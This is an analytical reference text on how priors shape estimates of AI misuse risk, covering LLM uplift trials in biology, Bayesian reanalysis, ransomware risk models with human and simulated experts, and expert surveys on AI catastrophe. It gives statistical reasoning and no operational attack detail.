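The designers' optimism was common. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people who predicted the result before it was known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (generalists selected for a record of accurate short-range predictions).

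| Expectation | Internet only | With LLMs | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-size calculation | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters predicted completion rates most accurately and the virologists least accurately, although Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between such small groups are noisy. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from LLMs. A prior on the ratio taken from the virologists would have been more accurate than one taken from the superforecasters, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters had in mind. Someone choosing a prior from this survey would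 therefore have to decide both which experts to use and which quantity to take from them.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and surveyed them again, and 65 replied. Their median forecast for the LLM group in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%, far below the 27% that the full group had predicted for 2025. The middle half of the answers ranged from 6% to 7.5%. The trial alone would not justify such close agreement, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, which may explain part of the agreement. Their views on the wider danger moved less. The median probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 did not change their answer.

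### Pooling the five tasks

Because so few people completed the sequence, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis that combines the results of all five tasks. Their hierarchical model allows the effect of LLM access to differ between tasks, but the estimate for each task draws on the others. The model also includes a term for each participant's general skill, because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next.

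For completion of the core sequence, the pooled model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that LLMs helped. Hong and colleagues then used the model to predict the effect on a "typical" task of the same kind that nobody in the trial had attempted. That prediction is the trial's best-known figure, a 1.42-fold increase with a credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The raw confidence interval for the core sequence happens to have the same upper limit, but it describes a different quantity.

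Pooling raises the ratio from 0.79 to 1.32 because the pooled model uses more information about each participant. The raw ratio uses one fact, whether the participant finished all three core tasks. The pooled model uses five, and the LLM group did better on most of the individual tasks. If the tasks were independent, the ratio for the whole sequence would be roughly the product of the observed ratios for the three core tasks, 1.25 × 0.85 × 1.54, or about 1.6. A model built from task results will therefore tend to put the LLM group ahead, even though only four of the nine people who finished all three core tasks were in that group.

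Pooling also makes the estimate look much more precise. On a logarithmic scale, the credible interval for the core sequence is about half as wide as the raw confidence interval. Narrowing the interval that much without pooling would have taken nearly four times as many participants. Part of the gain comes from additional data, and the rest comes from assumptions, mainly that the five tasks are similar enough to inform one another.

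The data provide little evidence about that assumption. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Adding a term for individual skill improved the score substantially, from about −363 to −309. Pooling across tasks improved it by less than 2 points, from −310.8 to −309.0. Both of these scores have standard errors of about 16, although the standard error of their difference would be smaller. With only five tasks, the prior on how much the effect varies between tasks could also matter, especially for the prediction about a new task.

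### How the paper reports its priors

Hong and colleagues describe their priors as "weakly informative" and meant to keep the parameters within a reasonable range. The text gives no numerical values, which have to be looked up in the public analysis code. The paper's sensitivity analysis compares the four versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. This is a useful check on the model's structure, but a prior sensitivity analysis would keep one structure and change the priors.

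In other respects the reporting is better than usual. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started, and a detailed analysis plan before anyone on the analysis team knew who was in which group. They disclose that they replaced the planned test with one suited to small counts, and that they lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended but before they knew the group assignments. With nine successes, decisions like these could change the result, so their timing matters. They also label the pooled analysis as post hoc, meaning they designed it after seeing the main results.

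In its summary for a general audience, Active Site writes that its confidence intervals are wide and that its best estimate of the uplift for an average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4. That range is the credible interval from the pooled model, which depends on a prior and on an analysis chosen afterwards, but Active Site mentions neither in the summary. The raw interval for the same outcome starts at 0.24. A reader would reasonably conclude that the trial had nearly ruled out a large negative effect of LLMs on performance, when the primary analysis had not.

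### A sceptic and an enthusiast

The following calculation, made for this reference and not by Hong and colleagues, illustrates how much a different prior could change the conclusion. It uses a pair of priors of the kind that clinical trial statisticians use to check whether a result would persuade people with opposite expectations.

Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because no effect is then zero, and halving and doubling are equally far from it. The natural logarithm of 1.42 is 0.351. The published interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is 1.264 wide on this scale. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations of a normal curve, so the standard deviation is 0.322. Under a normal curve with this mean and standard deviation, the probability that LLMs helped is 86%, almost the same as the published 85.5%, so the approximation is good enough.

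If the published estimate is y with standard deviation s, and the prior has mean m and standard deviation t, then

posterior mean = (m/t² + y/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²)

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/t² + 1/s²)

This is the same kind of weighted average as for Beta priors, except that the weights are precisions (1 divided by the square of the standard deviation). The published estimate has a precision of 9.6.

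The sceptical prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, represents someone who thinks LLMs probably make little difference and is 95% sure that the true ratio is between 0.68 and 1.48. Its precision is 25, so the published estimate gets only 28% of the weight. The posterior mean is 0.098, a ratio of about 1.10, with a credible interval of 0.79 to 1.54.

The enthusiastic prior is centred on a doubling, close to what the trial's designers and most forecasters expected. On the natural log scale, its mean is 0.693 and its standard deviation is 0.35, which allows for ratios from about 1 to 4. The published estimate gets 54% of the weight, and the posterior ratio is about 1.66, with an interval of 1.04 to 2.64.

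The sceptic therefore concludes that LLMs raised success by perhaps 10% and that there is a 28% chance they didn't help at all. The enthusiast concludes that they raised it by two thirds and is 98% sure that they helped. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same published estimate of 1.42. That estimate is almost exactly as likely under one prior as under the other, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

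This calculation counts prior information twice, because the published interval already includes the prior that Hong and colleagues used. How much this matters depends on how strong their "weakly informative" prior was. Suppose it acted like a normal curve centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 1, which would allow for ratios from about 0.14 to 7. Removing it would raise the estimate only from 1.42 to 1.48. If the standard deviation were 0.5, allowing for ratios from about 0.38 to 2.7, removing it would raise the estimate to 1.82. Many analysts would call either prior weakly informative, so readers need the actual values to judge a prior's influence. The real model has several priors on a different scale, so these figures don't estimate their actual influence.

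The proper remedy is to rerun the model with different priors. It is simpler to apply the two priors to the raw results, which don't already incorporate a prior.

| Result | As published | With the sceptical prior | With the enthusiastic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All core tasks (9 successes) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.98 (0.67–1.42) | 1.59 (0.88–2.89) |
| Cell culture (95 successes) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 1.17 (0.94–1.45) | 1.32 (1.04–1.68) |
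| Pooled, "typical" task | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | 1.10 (0.79–1.54) | 1.66 (1.04–2.64) |

The first two rows come from the same participants in the same trial. For the core sequence, the enthusiast's estimate is 63% higher than the sceptic's. Both estimates depend mostly on the prior, with the nine successes getting about 10% of the weight in one and 25% in the other. For cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, the gap is 13%. The enthusiast and the sceptic would still disagree about whether an effect of zero is plausible, but they would give a policymaker much the same advice about the size of the effect.

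The upper limits depend less on the prior than the estimates do. None of the intervals in the table reaches 3, so both the sceptic and the enthusiast could agree that mid-2025 LLMs did not triple novices' success at this work. Hong and colleagues similarly write that the trial probably rules out effects above 2.62 for a typical task. This limit is the trial's most useful finding about risk, and it is fairly robust to the choice of prior, although a reader with a strong enough belief in large effects could still reject it.

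### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered many written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having access to LLMs and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, under a single condition.

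LLMs helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task for which participants had received the key scientific paper, which left less for an LLM to find. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

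On the logarithmic scale, this estimate is 1.43 with a standard deviation of 0.245, so it is nearly six standard deviations from zero. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial is only about one standard deviation away. With the same sceptical prior, the ratio from Zhang and colleagues falls to 1.77, with an interval of 1.31 to 2.40. With the enthusiastic prior it is 3.27, with an interval of 2.21 to 4.85. The two readers now agree that LLMs helped. The sceptic's interval would include a ratio of 1 only if the prior's standard deviation were below about 0.09, which means being 95% sure in advance that LLMs change the odds of success by less than a fifth in either direction.

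With an effect this large, the sceptical prior doesn't change the direction of the result, but it more than halves the ratio, from 4.16 to 1.77. However, an estimate as high as 4.16 is several thousand times more likely under the enthusiastic prior than under the sceptical one. Someone who sees a result that their prior made almost impossible should usually reconsider the prior before reporting 1.77 as a best estimate.

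All this assumes that the published interval is accurate, which it may not be. Ten people supplied hundreds of the answers, and answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the interval is reliable only if its calculation allows for that. If the true standard deviation were twice as large, the sceptical prior would reduce the ratio to 1.23, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.76, and the sceptic could again doubt that LLMs helped. Participants also knew whether they had an LLM, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the test questions online. A prior on the size of the effect does not correct such biases.

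The larger ratio also concerns a different skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may struggle to spot an LLM's wrong answers or to know what to ask next, and that much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. Suppose an analyst nevertheless took 4.16 as the starting point for the laboratory, with the same standard deviation as the enthusiastic prior, 0.35. Combining this with the published laboratory estimate would give a ratio of 2.3, with an interval of 1.5 to 3.7, and the analyst would no longer accept that a tripling is unlikely. The disagreement would come almost entirely from assuming that success at a computer carries over to the bench, which neither study tested.

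Both studies used models from 2025, so applying their results to current systems requires an assumption about how much the old evidence still counts. Neuenschwander and colleagues faced a similar problem with placebo patients from earlier trials, and gave each one less weight than a new patient. Halving the weight of the published laboratory estimate would widen its interval from 0.74–2.62 to about 0.58–3.47. Nothing in the trial shows whether half is the right discount, and for a much more capable model the centre of the estimate would probably have to move too.

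## Misuse risk models: baselines and expert judgement

To turn the result of an uplift trial into expected harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. Misuse risk models estimate each of these. Attackers and victims publish little, so the estimates rely on partial records and expert judgement.

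### From attackers to annual damage

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI released a general method for such models, together with a set of models for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

The analyst first estimates these four inputs for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and then for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability.

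*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) works through a baseline for ransomware gangs that steal data from small and medium-sized companies, encrypt their files and demand money.

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Suppose AI increased the number of gangs by 20%, the attempts by 25% and the chance of success by a third, and left the harm per success unchanged. Together, these changes would double the damage, adding about $102 million a year. If the true number of gangs were 100 rather than 10, the same uplift would add more than $1 billion a year. A tenfold error in the baseline therefore causes a tenfold error in both the total risk and the harm that AI adds, although AI still doubles the damage. This means that setting a limit in dollars or deaths requires an accurate baseline, while a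 poor one is good enough for judging whether AI doubles the risk.

Multiplying the baseline doesn't work when it is zero, because the result is still zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume doesn't happen today. In such a case, the analyst has to estimate an absolute number of attackers with no record to start from.

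### Where the baseline comes from

Murray and colleagues took their baselines from government agencies, security companies, court cases and press reports. One expert reviewed each model, and they usually accepted the changes that the expert suggested. For the ransomware scenario they arrived at these values:

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
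| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

The figure of 10 gangs comes from a chain of assumptions. Criminal groups rent out ransomware to customers called affiliates, who carry out the attacks. Murray and colleagues assume 150 affiliates for each of the three largest groups and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in all. They assume about 200 of these are gangs of roughly ten people. They then assume 40% of the gangs attack companies of the right size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those break in through a software vulnerability, which leaves about 10.

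Some of these percentages could easily have been different. Murray and colleagues found reports of data theft in 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases, but chose a figure of about 40% from another source because it was the most directly usable. The higher figures include thefts without encryption, so they don't measure quite the same thing. Still, a share of 90% would have more than doubled the estimated number of gangs, to about 21.

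The 6.4% chance of success is also a product of estimates, one for each of the nine uncertain steps a gang has to get through. These include breaking in (60%), running its code on the victim's machines (50%) and encrypting the files (80%). If the true probability of each step were nine-tenths of its estimate, the chance of success would be about 2.5%.

Errors in different inputs partly cancel. A rough calculation that treats the inputs in the table as independent and approximately lognormal gives a 90% range for annual damage that spans a factor of roughly 90, even with the chance of success fixed at 6.4%.

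The baseline is also meant to describe a world without useful AI, although much of the data comes from the past two or three years. Murray and colleagues argue that AI models were too weak to matter for most of that time. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. If criminals were already getting some help from AI, the baseline includes part of the uplift, and the risk model counts it twice.

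### Nine experts and one scenario

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The nine worked only on the ransomware scenario, using a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. Superforecasters led the discussion.

The experts had to imagine an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one, then estimate the new value of each input. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. Ten inputs and five tasks per benchmark meant 50 sets of estimates for each expert. Each set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

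Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each set, using Beta distributions for probabilities and stretched Beta distributions for quantities such as the number of gangs. They linked the inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. A simulation then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Using one expert per draw preserves the connections between that person's answers.

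Entering a benchmark score into the network only selects the experts' estimates for that score. Despite its name, the network does not update those estimates on observed attacks. The result is a prior in the strict sense, because it is built from judgement and nobody has yet updated it with data on AI-assisted crime.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and only the spread on quantities grew noticeably as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason is that a step that already succeeds 70% of the time can improve by at most 43%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. But the discussion also revealed real differences of opinion. Some experts thought the main barrier to new gangs wasn't technical, since LockBit, once the leading ransomware group, had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using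 old ransomware code that anyone can download. Among the probabilities, one of the widest disagreements was over whether victims would pay, because it was unclear whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

Large estimates of unbounded quantities strongly affect the average. If eight experts expect AI to multiply the number of gangs by 1.5 and a ninth expects it to multiply the number by 20, the average multiplier is 3.6. In the actual results, the mean increase in total risk was above the 75th percentile of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of high draws accounted for much of it.

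Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 across experts, from 0.08 for one to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Since the nine experts are weighted equally, a mistake like this affects a ninth of the simulation.

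Murray and colleagues calculated how much the distribution of total risk would change if one input were known. Across their scenarios, all four inputs contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree. Better evidence on one of them, such as an uplift trial that precisely estimated the chance of success, would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and suggest using the models for comparisons, such as which attacks to defend against first. This is sensible for the baseline, because many baseline errors cancel when the result is a ratio. But the comparisons have another weakness, because a language model produced the uplift estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, which range from amateur phishing to espionage by states.

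### Language models as simulated experts

The human study took a long time and covered only one scenario. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, in effect using a language model as a source of priors. To support this, they cite 2024 forecasting research by Halawi and colleagues, which they read as showing that language models can produce reasonable, if not fully accurate, estimates.

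The ransomware scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the simulated figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each half of the human ones, the total would be an eighth as large. The human experts did expect a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large.

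The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did and gave less weight to extreme outcomes. The human experts became more uncertain as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had observed such systems. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern. All five simulated experts were the same language model with different instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people would be.

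The instructions also contained starting assumptions. Each described the specialist's "bias". One specialist was described as making conservative estimates of attackers' abilities, and another as averse to risk and strongly focused on security controls. These descriptions may partly explain the low estimates. The simulated experts were also sometimes inconsistent, giving a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one although they had been told that the AI could do both.

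Narrow ranges can even reverse the apparent effect of AI. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models implied that AI at the level of October 2025 *reduced* the risk. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, and they also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. The second reason matters because of how the fitted distribution for a quantity works. Its mean is

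(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The baseline number of gangs has a most likely value of 10 and, if 1 and 40 are treated for simplicity as the lowest and highest values, a mean of 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might keep 10 as the most likely value but give a range of 5 to 15, which has a mean of 10. AI would then appear to cut the number of gangs by about a quarter, even though the expert's best guess matched the baseline. Asking the same estimator for both the baseline and the AI figure would avoid much of this problem.

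Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts are closer to the truth. A human expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones, which should catch large errors but could miss a consistent bias. The two sets of estimates are probably best used as competing priors in a sensitivity analysis, with both results reported. Murray and colleagues do this for the ransomware scenario. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates, which were lower and more confident than the human ones for ransomware, so the uncertainty in those eight is probably greater than the published ranges suggest.

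### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Experts can also estimate a risk without breaking it into steps. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked respondents to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if LLMs reached various levels of ability.

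| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| LLMs match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports similar results for the generalists. The 0.3% it calls a baseline is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever help respondents expected AI to be giving by then. The risk without AI would be lower, so the fivefold rise to 1.5% does not measure uplift compared with having no AI.

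The rules of probability connect these answers. If C is the event that LLMs match the virologists, then

P(epidemic) = P(C) × P(epidemic given C) + P(not C) × P(epidemic given not C)

Someone who answers 0.3% overall and 1.5% given C must think C has less than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they give C a 10% chance, their forecast without C is about 0.17%, so C multiplies the risk by nine.

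Most of the experts thought C was unlikely in the near term and expected it only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. A respondent who held the median views and then learned this should have raised their estimate to 1.5%. Yet the median in the later survey by Parry and colleagues was again 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The samples differ, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. Perhaps the first group took a top score on the test as a sign of much broader progress, while the second group could see that the score had arrived without an obvious change in the danger. If so, the 1.5% reflects the broader progress that the first group imagined, and a high score alone would not justify it.

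The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A fivefold increase would raise the lower figure to 0.025% and the upper to 5%. The result therefore depends far more on which expert's baseline is used than on the estimated effect of AI. The 95% intervals in the Forecasting Research Institute's charts show uncertainty about the median, not the spread among experts.

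*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model and gives comparable figures. It estimates that AI could raise the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. This is not fully independent confirmation because, according to the acknowledgements, Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a forecasting survey.

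### What showing a baseline does to the answers

Murray and colleagues gave their experts a baseline for each input before asking about AI. This helps because, without a common baseline, disagreement about AI gets mixed up with disagreement about how much crime or terrorism there would be anyway. The epidemic forecasts show that disagreement about baselines can be large.

The drawback is anchoring, people's tendency to give answers close to a number they have just seen. Murray and colleagues raise this concern about their reviewers, who were given a finished baseline to check and might have produced a different one from scratch. They suggest that several experts could each build a model and then reconcile the results, though this would take more resources.

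A baseline can also change the estimated uplift. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts saw that gangs already succeeded 70% of the time at gaining higher access privileges. Their most consistent reason for expecting little improvement was that this rate was already high. If the baseline had been 40%, the same reasoning would have left room for a much larger uplift.

Whether a baseline error cancels out of the ratio depends on how the expert reasons. An expert who believes that AI will double the number of gangs will give a ratio of 2 whatever the baseline. Another might reason that about 30 gangs worldwide have the money and contacts to use AI in this way. That gives a ratio of 3 if the baseline is 10, but only about 1.4 if it is 21, the figure from a different source.

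Researchers could measure these effects directly by showing different baselines to randomly chosen respondents. With simulated experts, this would only require rerunning the same prompts with other numbers. The results might not carry over to people, but they would show how much the estimates for the other eight scenarios depend on the baselines in the prompts.

Agreement among respondents is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, because any number they have all seen can produce it. In the second round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, after respondents had seen one another's predictions, the range of outbreak forecasts narrowed markedly, even though the laboratory trial provided little evidence about outbreaks.

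### The charge of false precision

One objection to a figure like $102 million a year is that it suggests knowledge nobody has. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. They also note that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists. Some modellers prefer to report risk in broad bands, each covering about an order of magnitude.

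Murray and colleagues reply that numbers make disagreement useful because critics can find the exact input they dispute. Numerical predictions are also easier to refute than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage, because readers can compare a predicted tenfold increase with the losses that follow.

Murray and colleagues' own ransomware baseline is a good test of this reply. The records they collected suggest about three to six successful attacks a year per affiliate, which in their model is a whole gang of about ten people. At one point, however, they treat three or four attacks as the total for each member, or about 35 for the gang. Their final inputs imply about 13 per gang (200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate). Depending on how this ambiguous statistic is read, and with everything else unchanged, annual damage would range from $24 million at three successes per gang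 to $280 million at 35, more than a tenfold difference.

Because the estimates are published as numbers rather than as a label such as "moderate", critics can both raise this objection and help to resolve it. As a check, Murray and colleagues use a figure of $813 million for ransoms paid worldwide in 2024. They estimate that about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, 100 of them in the ten gangs. If everyone earned about the same, global payments would be 30 times what the ten gangs receive. The model's figure of thirteen successes per gang would then imply about $630 million in global payments, compared with $150 million for three successes and $1.7 billion for 35. Thirteen comes closest of the three to the reported total, and about 16 would match it.

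This check is possible because a total for ransom payments exists. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, so the uplift can't be checked in the same way. The published estimates from human and simulated experts differ, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and there is no way yet to tell which group is more accurate.

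## Expert surveys: how the question sets the starting point

Surveys about AI catastrophe usually collect a single number for the whole outcome, such as a 5% chance of human extinction, whereas misuse risk models at least show which inputs an expert supplied. The survey number combines the respondent's prior with the evidence that updated it, and nobody can separate the two. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes such figures as experts' best guesses.

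Many respondents probably have no number in mind until they read the question, so its wording, answer scale and examples can supply their starting view. Becker and colleagues found in 2023 that households' average inflation forecasts depended on the midpoint and width of the answer ranges they were shown. Question format can affect specialists too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who had to mark several probabilities on one line, with only 0, 0.5 and 1 as guides. The experts seemed to space their marks partly for neatness.

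### Four questions about a similar outcome

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The research group AI Impacts ran it in October 2023. The combined forecast for when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in this one. Because opinion was changing that quickly, and the survey predates all of today's leading AI systems, its answers, including those on extinction, are best read as beliefs of 2023.

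Nearly all respondents answered a general question in which they assumed that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most also answered one of three direct questions, assigned at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The broad version did not specify how this would happen, the second specified that humans would be unable to control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The means for the direct questions come from the 2024 preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues.

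| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question, "extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 37.8% |
| Direct, broad version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Direct, humans unable to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| Direct, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41.2% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the mean for loss of control is 3.2 points higher than for the broad version. Going by the published standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording is almost certainly responsible. The 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, had a gap of 4.8 points in the same direction. Perhaps the phrase about control brings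 to mind a concrete story that respondents to the broad version have to think of themselves.

The medians make this effect look bigger than it is, because people like round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. With the broad version, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median was 5%. With the control version, 51.4% did, so the median was 10%. A difference of about four percentage points therefore doubled the median. Medians can also hide differences. Three of the four questions have the same median of 5%, although their means range from 9% to 16.2%.

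Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent. That is fair if they mean that, on all four questions, a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of disaster. The size of the risk is less certain, because the general question produced a lower mean than any of the direct ones, even though an "extremely bad" outcome should include extinction as well as other disasters. Unlike a direct question about extinction, the general question makes people give some weight to good outcomes, because they have to divide 100% among five possibilities.

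The trend in researchers' worry also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell by about a third, from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the broad direct version barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered the direct version in 2022, but that is enough to make a drop of a third on that question unlikely.

Question format had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which AI would have a given probability of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half for the probability that it would do so by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two formats equal weight. Using only the first would have given 2040, and using only the second would have given 2057. The equal weighting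 is in effect a model setting, and according to the preprint, nobody knows which format is more accurate.

When AI Impacts asked about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. For example, people in the occupations group had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one before they were asked about all occupations.

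### The people who did not answer

Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field was.

AI Impacts tried to reduce response bias and check for it. It offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, and its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Neither characteristic had much to do with people's answers about risk. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the survey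 doesn't seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts and campaigners.

Public records don't reveal what a non-respondent thinks about extinction, however. A simple calculation gives an idea of what could be missing. Let r be the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and suppose such people were k times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share among all the researchers contacted is then

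r / (r + k(1 − r))

For the general question, r is 37.8%. The true share is about 29% if k is 1.5 and about 23% if k is 2. Nothing in the survey shows that k was as high as 2, but the checks AI Impacts could make don't rule it out.

There is some evidence that people who have thought more about the issue are more worried about it. On the direct questions, the median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the issue and 5% among those who had thought little. For the general question, two of the paper's tables conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, the median is 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group were above 10%. Grace and colleagues note that the direction of cause is unclear, since thinking about a risk may improve a forecast,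 but people who are already worried also think about it more.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest format effect on record comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Asked for percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". It listed ten examples of known odds beside the question, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is lower than 5% by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is lower than 2% by a factor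 of 600,000.

Neither format is neutral. On a percentage scale, the whole numbers from 1 to 99 come to mind most easily, so a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1%" without meaning one chance in a hundred. The examples in the other format suggest that tiny probabilities are normal answers, and the median answers were not far from the probability in the newborn president example. The format may also affect answers without any examples. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a risk of "1 in 20" as greater than one of "5%". Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" might therefore give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. That research is about how people read probabilities, not how they produce them, so it can only suggest a cause.

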